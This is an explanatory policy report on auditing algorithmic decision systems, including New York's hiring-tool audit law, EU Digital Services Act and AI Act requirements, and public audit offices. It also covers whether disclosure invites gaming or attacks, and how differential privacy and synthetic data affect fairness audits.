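The ratio can be misleading if applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where they could calculate such ranges, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share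 of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed even less because the auditors used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats anyone. The law permits made-up test data if an employer has too few real records. It also lets an employer use records pooled from several companies, so the audit may contain little information about that employer's own hiring.

The mandate does not guarantee the auditor much access either. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their tools, and they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's system or training data.

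### Why so few audits appeared

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates. Only 267 were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and 14 of those had published an audit.

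The researchers could not say that the others had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

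Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, which may cost the employer far more than the fine for publishing nothing. In related interviews, auditors said that some clients had paid to audit a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. The students' findings fit this account, since only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But many employers do publish unfavourable figures. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios.

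The city did little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency, a serious failure because enforcement depends on complaints. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

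New York City's Local Law 144 gives a rejected job applicant fairly little. The employer must give notice that it uses an automated hiring tool, but it need not offer a human review unless another law requires one. The applicant cannot sue under Local Law 144 and must take a discrimination claim to the city's human rights commission or to court under other laws.

Organisations gain more from these laws than individuals do. Gerchick and one co-author work for the American Civil Liberties Union, and their team turned the scattered reports into a public dataset. The work took hundreds of hours, partly because New York City keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

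### Audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the firm, but may not use the same one for more than ten years in a row. As *Addressing the regulatory gap* explains, the platform must give the firm access to relevant data and premises and answer questions about its algorithms. New York's auditors are guaranteed much less access.

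The firm rates the platform's compliance as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the rating is negative, the firm recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or justify an alternative. The rating concerns the platform's legal duties, so a positive rating does not show that the platform treats a particular group fairly.

The 2026 reports began to appear late this year. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that child safety dominated them. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can evidently contradict the company that pays it, although the first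 negative rating had not changed Pornhub's policy.

The platforms' own risk assessments, published alongside the audits, often lack the figures that an outsider would need. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. But it was unclear how many AI-generated videos it had missed, so nobody can calculate how well the labelling works.

Tech Policy Press has put the reports into a searchable library that people can question through an AI assistant. A union could use it to find what a job site wrote about discrimination in its adverts, then quote the passage in a complaint or help a university draft a request for the underlying data. The search matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that describes the same problem in different words.

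### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. Providers do this assessment themselves for most high-risk systems. Independent assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and some biometric systems. Hiring software therefore gets less outside checking before sale in the EU than New York's law requires, though the EU's requirements are much broader.

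Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. The benefits office in the invented city would have to describe who might be harmed and how, and what it would do about complaints. The Act's preamble suggests that the office could involve representatives of affected groups, but the Act does not require it. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire for these assessments, and organisations can reuse parts of their data protection assessments. This will save work, but an office that fills in the questionnaire without consulting the people affected is unlikely to discover that a landlord has renumbered forty flats.

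A public database will list most high-risk systems, and public bodies will have to register their use of these systems with a summary of the rights assessment. Police and migration systems go into a section that the public cannot see. Providers that consider their system exempt because it poses no significant risk must still register it, though the amendments reduced the detail required. Outsiders can therefore see which providers have claimed that exemption, which partly avoids New York's problem of null compliance.

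People can ask the organisation that made a decision to explain the main reasons for it and the part a high-risk system played. Unlike the similar right under the GDPR, this one also applies when a human made the final decision. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents and training data from the provider.

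Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documents that the Act requires. Since the amendments, they have to request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers under other laws, so the Dutch human rights institute could still demand records directly, as it did over childcare benefits.

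### The new timetable

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main rules now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or benefits. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

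The rules exempt systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, so the benefits office might be able to run an unchanged scoring program for several more years.

The delay covers only one chapter of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter, has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these have been postponed, so an office could argue that claimants have to wait. Market surveillance authorities have also been able to use their enforcement powers since August, but only where governments have set up these authorities, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes.

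Enforcement against developers of general-purpose AI models also began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its model or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines. Affected groups have no right to be appointed. The Act expressly lets businesses that build on a model complain about its developer, but it gives no equivalent right to people who are only affected by the model.

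The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that count as very large platforms or search engines, or are built into them. The Office is supposed to look first at their risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT now falls into this group, so a claimants' organisation worried about its advice on benefits should watch for OpenAI's first audit.

### Civil society still has no right of access

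In *Addressing the regulatory gap*, Hartmann and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act, unlike its Digital Services Act, has no provision on data for researchers. Under the AI Act, academics and civil society cannot demand data or access to a model, even for a high-risk system. Hartmann and colleagues called for amendments to give them these rights, and also to let non-profits and investigative journalists get platform data.

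None of the European Union's 2026 changes, which are explained in the new regulation's preamble, gives researchers, unions or non-profits a right to inspect a system. The claimants' clinic will be able to read the database entry, request explanations for its clients and complain, but it still won't be able to test the scoring program or count wrongful flags. It could ask an equality body to obtain the documents, but it can't make that body act or share its findings.

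The best argument for closing the gap is that self-assessments and paid audits mostly check whether an owner has followed the rules, while outsiders look for harms that the rules may not mention. A right for outsiders to audit would not have to include full access. Hartmann and colleagues list several audits that found bias with only black-box access. After one of these audits, companies improved facial recognition for Black women. Black-box access would help the clinic less, because the clinic also needs totals from real cases.

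### Public audit offices and registers

A public audit office avoids the main weakness of the mandates above because the organization it audits neither chooses nor pays it. The Netherlands Court of Audit picked nine algorithms the government was using, partly by how risky they were and how much they affected people. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that only three met all the court's basic requirements.

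The police did not check for bias in their system for predicting where incidents would happen. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The report went to parliament and the public on the same day, and the responsible minister promised to work with the organisations on the problems.

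People affected by these systems got findings from inside government without having to request them, and few of them could have obtained those findings themselves. But the Court chose the systems and the questions. It also checked only nine algorithms, at one point in time, so the audit told people nothing about other algorithms that scored them.

Registers cover more systems in less depth. In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a national register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, explained how employees handled applications the model had flagged. A claimants' organisation can learn from such an entry that a system exists and which documents to request under freedom of information law. But the system's owner writes the entry, so it isn't an audit.

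Owners can also leave systems out. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools but relies on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson said this year's list was the longest so far, which could mean better reporting, more tools or both.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills in the US Congress illustrate different answers to the question of who should evaluate AI systems. None has become law.

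- **The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022** would have had companies assess their own systems. They were to consult outsiders, including representatives of affected groups, but those groups would have had no right to inspect anything.
- **The VET AI Act of 2024** would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, and a committee recommend what qualifications they should need. It gave affected groups no right to carry out an evaluation.
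- **The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024** would have required independent auditors for systems that could plausibly cause harm, and let individuals sue companies that broke the law.

The third would help affected people most. A union or a claimants' group would still not choose the auditor, but unlike applicants in New York, someone harmed by a system would not have to wait for an agency to act.

### Should auditors need accreditation?

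New York's experience supports some form of accreditation. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors had interpreted the rule differently. An accrediting body could enforce a single method. It could also discipline auditors who leak secrets, which would give owners less reason to refuse them deep access. The AI Act already requires notified bodies to keep information confidential and lets them obtain training data and, if necessary, the trained model.

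But accreditation does not make an auditor independent of a paying client. Professional auditors examined the German payments company Wirecard several times without uncovering its fraud, which journalists eventually exposed. In New York, one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though clients may not have published any failures.

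In the trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when the inspected firm did not choose or pay them. This is stronger evidence than the single case of Pornhub, which did not get a favourable rating from FTI Consulting even though the auditor depended on the company. It would probably be better for a regulator to assign accredited auditors and pay them from a levy on the companies they audit.

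Even then, the auditors would answer the regulator's questions rather than those of the people affected. A mandate could partly address this at little expense by requiring owners to publish totals for each group, like those Amsterdam gave reporters, including how many people the system wrongly flagged. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of machine-readable audits that keeps old versions. The claimants' clinic could then recalculate the results itself, apply a different measure of fairness, and see whether the gap between groups had narrowed since the year before.

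## Does opening a system help people cheat or attack it?

A formula might show people how to avoid an investigation, but totals for each group, like those Amsterdam gave reporters, don't. Owners who refuse to go beyond totals raise four main objections: claimants will game the rules, attackers will find flaws in the software, suppliers will lose trade secrets, and access to powerful AI models will spread dangerous abilities. Owners often treat these as one objection, although a restriction that deals with one can be useless against another. For instance, removing passwords from published code protects a database but doesn't stop anyone from misstating their savings.

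### When does gaming pay?

Gaming means changing one's behaviour or declarations to get a better result from a system without meeting its purpose. In the basic model, a person does this when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

chance that the change works × value of the better result > cost of the change + chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a claimant in the invented city scores 75, five points above the threshold for a visit. A visit would cost her about €300 in late payments and lost time. The program adds 10 points for a third child and 10 points for declared savings above €5,000. She has three children and savings of €5,400.

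She could lose the points for the child only by sending one of her children to live elsewhere, which would cost her €3,600 a year in child supplements alone. But she can lose the points for savings just by falsely writing €4,900 on the form. She estimates a 5% chance of detection and a €2,000 penalty, so the expected cost of the lie is 0.05 × €2,000 = €100.

| | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
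|---|---|---|---|
| Send a child away, formula public | €300 | At least €3,600 | No |
| Understate savings, formula public | €300 | €100 | Yes |
| Understate savings, formula secret | €30 | €100 | No |
| Understate savings, office gets the balance from the bank | €0 | €100 | No |

In the third row, she doesn't know whether savings count, and guesses that the lie has a one in ten chance of sparing her a visit. Secrecy deters her from lying, but so does checking the figure.

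Secrecy deters people less when they have more to hide. Suppose a visit to her neighbour would also uncover an overpayment of €3,000. With a secret formula and the same odds, his expected gain is 0.1 × 3,300 = €330, so he understates his savings just in case. If the office gets his savings balance from the bank, lying doesn't help him either.

*Strategic Classification* (2015) modelled this problem as a game between a "Jury", which designs a rule, and a "Contestant", who can respond by changing their features at a cost. The Jury can plan for that response. For example, if the office expects people to reduce their savings by €500, it can start adding points at €4,500. For some types of cost, a computer can efficiently find a rule that is close to the best possible. In general, though, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

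A stricter rule also hurts honest people. A claimant who truthfully declares €4,700 now gets ten extra points. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this kind of harm as "social burden", the average cost that people who deserve a good result would have to bear to get it.

The early models treated every response to a rule as manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) points out that a rule can also lead people to improve, for example by obtaining a qualification. If the benefits office adds points for late forms, publishing that rule should encourage people to send their forms on time, which the office presumably wants.

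### When is secrecy justified?

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that harmful gaming is possible only in a narrow range of cases. The score has to rely on features that are loosely tied to what the system's owner wants to know. People also have to be able to change those features with reasonable effort or expense, and know enough about the formula to find a change that works. If any of these conditions fails, the owner gains little from secrecy.

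An owner can therefore often disclose part of a system safely. It can generally publish what a score is designed to predict, because claimants can't change that. It can usually name its data sources too, and it can often list the features if it withholds their weights. The list of features may be the most useful part for an auditor, because it is easier to understand than the formula.

The US tax authority, the IRS, discloses much less. According to Cofone and Strandburg, it keeps secret both the formula that helps select tax returns for audit and each taxpayer's score. Judges have accepted that people could use their scores to avoid an audit. The case for secrecy seems fairly strong, because taxpayers supply many of the figures and could adjust them until the score fell. But this argument doesn't justify hiding the share of each group that the IRS audits, because knowing that share wouldn't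 help anyone cheat on their taxes.

Cofone and Strandburg argued that complex formulas would be hard to game because people would struggle to understand them. That argument is weaker now that a claimant can give a published formula to an AI assistant and ask for the easiest change that would bring the score below the threshold. The change may still be too hard to make, but complexity alone no longer offers much protection.

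Their point about owners' motives is stronger. An owner can use the threat of gaming to hide bias or careless work. A score built on weak features is both easier to game and harder to defend, so an owner who insists that its formula would stop working if published gives auditors a reason to examine it.

### What people did when they learned the rules

The clearest field evidence of gaming after disclosure comes from Colombia. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the poverty scores of about 18 million people in urban areas. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and families at or below 47 could get subsidised health insurance. In 1997 the government gave the formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, which did not affect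 benefits, showed no such gap.

The evidence suggests that officials did more of the cheating than claimants. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all scored 31. The jump at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. The jump seemed to be smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation.

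Colombia had thus given the formula to the people who processed the forms, but not to those who might have checked their work. Some families probably cheated too, as there were stories of people hiding possessions or even borrowing children. Colombia later began checking people's declarations against 34 public and private databases, according to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation. Such checks make lying harder without keeping the formula secret, but they reduce people's privacy.

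In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested how well ordinary people could game a model. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income, while others could earn money for seeming to have other traits, such as intelligence. When participants learned how the model worked, the predictions of standard models got 23% worse on average. The predictions of models designed to account for gaming got only about 8% worse, because these models relied less on behaviour that is easy to fake, such as sending text messages.

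The participants earned money for fooling the app and risked no penalty. Benefit claimants risk losing their income or being prosecuted if they lie, so the effect on a benefits score would probably be smaller.

People also guess at formulas that remain secret. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to add questions to a census that helps decide who gets benefits. Households in randomly chosen provinces had to say whether they owned a flat-screen television. In a separate survey about six months later, they were 15% less likely than other households to report owning one, although sales figures showed that they hadn't bought fewer. The government never released the formula and didn't use the answers about televisions, but the question still made people cautious. A year later, the effect had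 disappeared, and a similar question about mobile phone SIM cards had no detectable effect.

These studies concern eligibility and rewards, not scores that select people for fraud checks. No field study appears to have measured what claimants do after an agency publishes the formula for such a score. France may provide the first evidence because its family-benefit fund, CNAF, has published its new formula.

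The weights listed by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the lawyer challenging the score, give households few easy ways to game it. An income of twice the minimum wage cuts the odds of a predicted overpayment by at least half, but a household that falsely declared that much would lose benefits. Receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits raises the odds, and the obvious way to avoid that is to claim less. If a household could be receiving child maintenance, the formula for months without pre-filled income declarations multiplies the odds by 1.9 whether or not the household declares any, so leaving it out would not lower them.

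One variable in that formula does look easy to game. Declaring a switch to self-employment multiplies the odds by 1.8, so a person who conceals the switch gets a lower score. But people who want to hide their earnings already have a reason to conceal it, and publishing the weight merely gives them another.

Before publication, a working group of CNAF's ethics committee recommended sharing the model's documentation widely to reduce suspicion and allow an informed debate. The minutes, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), don't mention gaming, but they record a worry that figures on single parents' errors could revive old accusations that these parents hide jobs or partners. CNAF could now look for gaming as Camacho and Conover did, by checking whether declarations have started to bunch at the points where the formula changes.

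The objection that access helps people game a system applies mostly to publication. An auditor who receives the weights in confidence can test them without telling claimants how to lower their scores. A lawyer at the legal-aid clinic, though, may feel obliged to tell a client how to avoid a visit. It would be safer for a statistician who doesn't advise claimants to hold the weights and report the findings to the clinic.

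### Could attackers use the code?

An attacker wants to get into the office's computers to steal records or change decisions. Security engineers generally hold that a system's safety should not depend on secret code. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. An owner can replace a stolen key quickly but can't easily replace a whole program. Code also leaks, and attackers can often find flaws without it. Björkegren and colleagues warn that "security through obscurity" exposes systems to substantial risk.

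Even so, Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had reason to worry about publishing BOSCO's code, since the program connects to databases of personal information. Kerckhoffs's principle is advice for designing systems, and an old government program may not follow it. If the program has a serious unfixed flaw, publication could help an attacker find it before the ministry or a well-meaning expert does.

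Civio's published case file includes a list of questions for the agency report's author and a rebuttal from the state's lawyers. *The Paradox of Efficiency* (Valdivia, 2022), which includes a contribution from Civio's lawyer, bases the argument for disclosure on the rule of law. If nobody can read the code, a person refused the discount can't tell which rule the program applied, and judges can't check whether the government followed the law.

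An example in the article also suggests a technical answer to the agency. Suppose a program accepts households that have more than four members and earn less than €15,000. If a programmer accidentally reverses both inequality signs, the program will accept small households with higher incomes and reject large, poor ones. An auditor who sees that line of code can spot the error immediately, but the line gives an attacker no way into the database. An attacker would be more interested in how the program logs in to other systems and handles the data that users enter.

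The ministry could therefore publish the eligibility rules and hold back the code that connects to the databases. If the two are hard to separate, as they may be in a badly organised program, outside experts could inspect the whole program on the ministry's premises and report flaws privately, so that the ministry could fix them before publication. Attackers can use AI tools to search code for flaws, which makes the inspection more urgent, but the same tools also make it much cheaper.

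This objection is weaker still for a simple risk score, because knowing how many points it assigns for a change of address doesn't help anyone break into a server.

### Trade secrets

A supplier mainly worries that competitors will copy its product. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains that software companies often prefer trade secrets to patents because patents are expensive, are not always available for software and expire after 20 years, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it. The law protects the owner against people who obtain the secret by lying, spying or fraud, but not against those who work it out from the product or have the same idea independently.

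Testing a system through its inputs and outputs is therefore not in itself theft of a trade secret, although a contract may forbid it. The supplier can show its code to an auditor without losing protection if the auditor has a duty to keep it confidential.

Courts routinely handle such material. A judge can issue a confidentiality order that specifies who may read the code, where they may read it and what they may use it for. Anyone who breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court. The order can exclude people who work for the supplier's competitors, which would not normally rule out a legal-aid clinic's expert. The parties can black out the valuable passages in the public record, and the judge can compare the redacted version with the original to make sure the supplier hasn't hidden anything else.

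These tools can disadvantage affected groups. If an order covers the expert's conclusions as well as the code, the next claimant has to start again with a new lawsuit and a new expert. The order should protect the formula but let the expert publish error rates and gaps between groups. A competitor can't build a scoring program from the fact that four in five flags are wrong. The supplier may lose customers if that fact is published, but a court should be slow to treat embarrassment as the loss of a trade secret.

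A public body can avoid much of this dispute by negotiating access when it buys the system, since it will have much less leverage after signing the contract. The contract can require the supplier to accept outside audits, give auditors the code and documentation, and allow the results to be published. The public body needs these terms for its own sake too. Cofone and Strandburg note that suppliers can use secrecy to avoid accountability to their customers as well as to the people their tools score.

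### Why powerful AI models are different

The weights of a general-purpose model are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, retrain it to comply with dangerous requests, and share it. The developer can't take the copy back. By contrast, if the benefits office's formula leaks, some people may avoid a visit until the office changes it.

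Some tests are dangerous in themselves. Evaluators need difficult questions and correct answers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a record of the model succeeding could serve as instructions. It makes sense to limit such tests, and any access to the weights of the most capable models, to vetted specialists working in secure conditions. But if a developer has already released a model's weights to the public, withholding them from an auditor adds no security.

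The danger of weights spreading is not a good reason to refuse tests for bias or error. A claimants' organisation that wants to compare a chatbot's benefits advice in Arabic and German needs permission to ask thousands of questions, a version of the model that stays the same during the test and, ideally, a sample of answers to real users. It does not need the weights or any hazardous material. Someone rejected by a hiring tool built on such a model mostly needs the employer's instructions to the model and the results for each group.

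Deeper access can still be useful for such tests because it helps auditors notice false answers, as Goyal and colleagues found. An auditor with reason to distrust the developer could ask for remote execution or for supervised work on the developer's machines.

The hardest cases lie in between. When a women's organisation tests whether a chatbot will help a stalker, for example, a real stalker may be able to use some of the answers. The organisation doesn't need the model's weights either, but the developer could reasonably ask it to use a designated account and leave the most harmful answers out of its report.

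### Which restriction fits which objection?

The table lists the narrowest restriction that seems sufficient for each objection, along with what an auditor could still have.

| Objection | What could do harm | Narrowest restriction | What an auditor can still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants will game the rules | Weights and thresholds for features that people can cheaply misstate | Withhold these from the public, but not from auditors, until the owner can check the declarations | The weights, in confidence; the score's purpose, data sources and totals for each group, free to publish |
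| Attackers will find flaws | Passwords, server details and unrepaired flaws | Remove passwords and server details, and delay publishing the risky code until the owner has fixed it | The scoring rules immediately; the remaining code under supervision |
| Suppliers will lose trade secrets | Code and methods that a competitor could copy | A confidentiality order or contract, with redactions in the public version | The full code, in confidence; error rates and gaps between groups, free to publish |
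| Access to AI models will spread dangerous abilities | The weights of the most capable models, and hazardous questions and answers | Limit these to vetted specialists in secure conditions | Enough queries to an unchanging version, and records of answers, to test for bias and error |

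## How much privacy must be given up for a useful audit?

Privacy is a harder objection than gaming, hacking or trade secrets, because those mostly threaten the system's owner, while the records describe the claimants. To find out whether the benefits office in the invented city treats people differently by religion, disability or ethnic origin, someone has to hold a list of those details for each claimant. If the list leaks, or the office later uses it to choose whom to investigate, the audit will have harmed the people it was supposed to help. Claimants have reason to worry, since the Dutch childcare model and the French family-benefit score both gave some foreign nationals higher risk scores.

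Owners usually respond by handing over less data. They may send a sample, delete some columns, or offer totals or artificial records instead of real ones. Each method protects claimants to some degree, but some ruin the audit.

### Auditing with damaged data

Zaccour and colleagues measured the damage by simulating audits on two public American datasets. One covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the other covered 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. They trained one model to predict who would reoffend within three years and another to predict who had public health insurance. They kept 30% of the records to audit whether each model treated racial groups differently. They also made a heavily biased version of each case by assigning 95% of the positive predictions to the disadvantaged group.

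The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access:

- totals for each group, like the four counts that Amsterdam sent to reporters
- individual records, with the model's predictions
- individual records without predictions, so that the auditor had to train a copy of the model

The researchers first ran each audit on undamaged data over 100 random splits and noted the range that contained 95% of the results. They then damaged the data in five ways and counted how many new results fell within that range. They also checked whether an auditor would see a gap that did not exist, miss a real one, or name the wrong group as the victim.

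| Damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only 30% of the records | On average, 68% of results stayed in range |
| Remove fields, starting with the least important | Unreliable after 5 to 7 fields for the parole model, and after 2 or 3 for the insurance model |
| Delete 1% of the values in five key fields, for the disadvantaged group only | 72% in range with the real model, 25% with a copy |
| Add random noise to the totals | All in range at ordinary privacy settings, if the totals covered everyone |
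| Replace the records with synthetic ones | At most 8% in range, for the three generators with published figures |

Small samples could even point to the wrong group. In the parole data, the model was less favourable to Black parolees by seven percentage points, yet over 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, suggested that white parolees were worse off. Sampling error alone would produce lower rates. For one fixed model, the standard formula gives at most about 1% for 1,000 people and 6% for 500. The researchers added other variation by retraining the model for each split and resampling the data. The clinic would therefore probably face a smaller risk of naming the wrong group than the study suggests, and it could reduce that risk further by reporting a margin of error.

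Missing fields matter only if the auditor has to run the records through the model. If the clinic receives the flags that the office actually issued, deleting the column for savings does not change the measured gap between groups. If the clinic has to score the records itself, the same deletion gives many claimants the wrong score, and the loss of a single important field can be enough to mislead the audit. In the heavily biased cases, missing fields pushed the measured gap toward zero, which favours the owner. Auditors often do not know which fields the model uses, so they cannot tell that one is missing. Privacy is no reason to withhold the list of fields, because the list contains no personal data.

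An AI system's owner may justify giving auditors little data by citing data minimisation, the GDPR principle that limits personal data to what is necessary. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the principle also requires the data to be adequate for its purpose. A dishonest owner can use minimisation as a plausible excuse for choosing a sample that makes the system look good. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* describes an audit set-up in which the owner is liable if the records it submits are not good enough to assess the system.

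### Adding noise to totals

Exact totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose the office reports that it flagged 75 of the 500 claimants born abroad in one district. A week later, after one man has moved away, it reports 74 of 499. Anyone who knows that he moved can work out that the office had flagged him.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figures. It guarantees that any result would be almost as likely if one person's record were missing. Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record. For any set of possible results *S*,

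P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D′* is in *S*).

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, including the man's record can make a result at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as it would be without it.

A common method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It draws a positive or negative random number from a distribution in which small numbers are likelier than large ones, and adds it to the count. The typical size of the noise is its scale:

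scale = sensitivity ÷ ε.

Sensitivity is the most that one person can change the result. One claimant can change a count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−*t* ÷ scale). For *t* = 6, that is e^−3, or about 5%.

If the size of the group is public, the office would therefore publish a figure between 69 and 81 about 95% of the time, instead of exactly 75. The share flagged would appear as between 13.8% and 16.2%, which is accurate enough to distinguish 15% from 5%, while the noise would hide a change of one person. At ε = 0.05 the scale would be 20, and the published figure could easily fall anywhere from 15 to 135, which would be useless for a group of 500.

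Sampling error often adds more uncertainty than the noise does. If the 500 people were a random sample of a larger group, sampling error would make the 15% uncertain by about three percentage points in each direction, compared with 1.2 points from the noise at ε = 0.5. This helps explain why Zaccour and colleagues found that how low ε could be set without much risk of a wrong conclusion depended on the number of people. With 1,000 people, auditors were very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion at ε = 0.5 or above, and with more than 5,000, ε could be as low as 0.05.

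Avoiding a wrong conclusion is a looser standard than getting the size of the gap right, however. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, only 8% to 63% of results fell within the range from the undamaged audit, depending on the case. (The published figures for the less biased cases are the same for 1,000 people as for 5,000, so some of them may be a copying error.)

Noise also limits how many questions an auditor can ask, because each new question about the same people uses up part of the privacy budget. If the office allows a total of 0.5 and the clinic wants ten overlapping breakdowns, each gets 0.05, which makes the results useless, as described above. The same amount of noise distorts percentages more in small groups. In a group of 40 migrant mothers, noise of up to six people either way is an error of up to 15 percentage points.

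The auditor needs to know how much noise the owner has added. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over allegations of discriminatory housing adverts. It agreed to keep the demographic mix of each advert's audience close to that of the users who could have seen it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that an outside reviewer, whom Meta proposes and pays, checks figures to which Meta has added noise. Meta has not told even the reviewer the value of ε, which determines how much noise is added. If the reviewer ran its own test and got a different answer, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise.

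Imana and colleagues also doubt that the reviewer's data needs this protection, since strict legal terms presumably govern it. Disclosing ε would not weaken anyone's privacy, because the guarantee holds even when ε is public, so an agreement on access should require the owner to disclose it.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic data consists of records of imaginary people, generated by a program that has learned the statistical patterns in the real records. It appeals to auditors because it looks like individual data, so they can ask new questions at any time.

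Simulations by Zaccour and colleagues give a strong reason to avoid synthetic records in fairness audits. The researchers tried four generators, and the synthetic records understated every real gap between groups. With one generator, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally whether the real gap was small or large. The researchers conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in such audits.

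Yuan and Wang (2025) are more optimistic in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. They propose that an auditor convert the real records into synthetic ones on receipt and then discard the originals, leaving no real records for hackers to steal. This would benefit a small clinic with poor security. They tested this on three datasets and concluded that synthetic data generally preserves fairness properties, because the average error was below 0.1 for every model.

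Their own figures give little reason for optimism, because an average error of nearly 0.1 is large when most gaps are below 0.2. In census records of about 30,000 Americans, one model that predicted who had a high income had a gap of 0.193 between women and men. In the synthetic version the gap was 0.011, so an auditor using it would have cleared the model. On the COMPAS data the gap shrank less, from 0.131 to 0.081.

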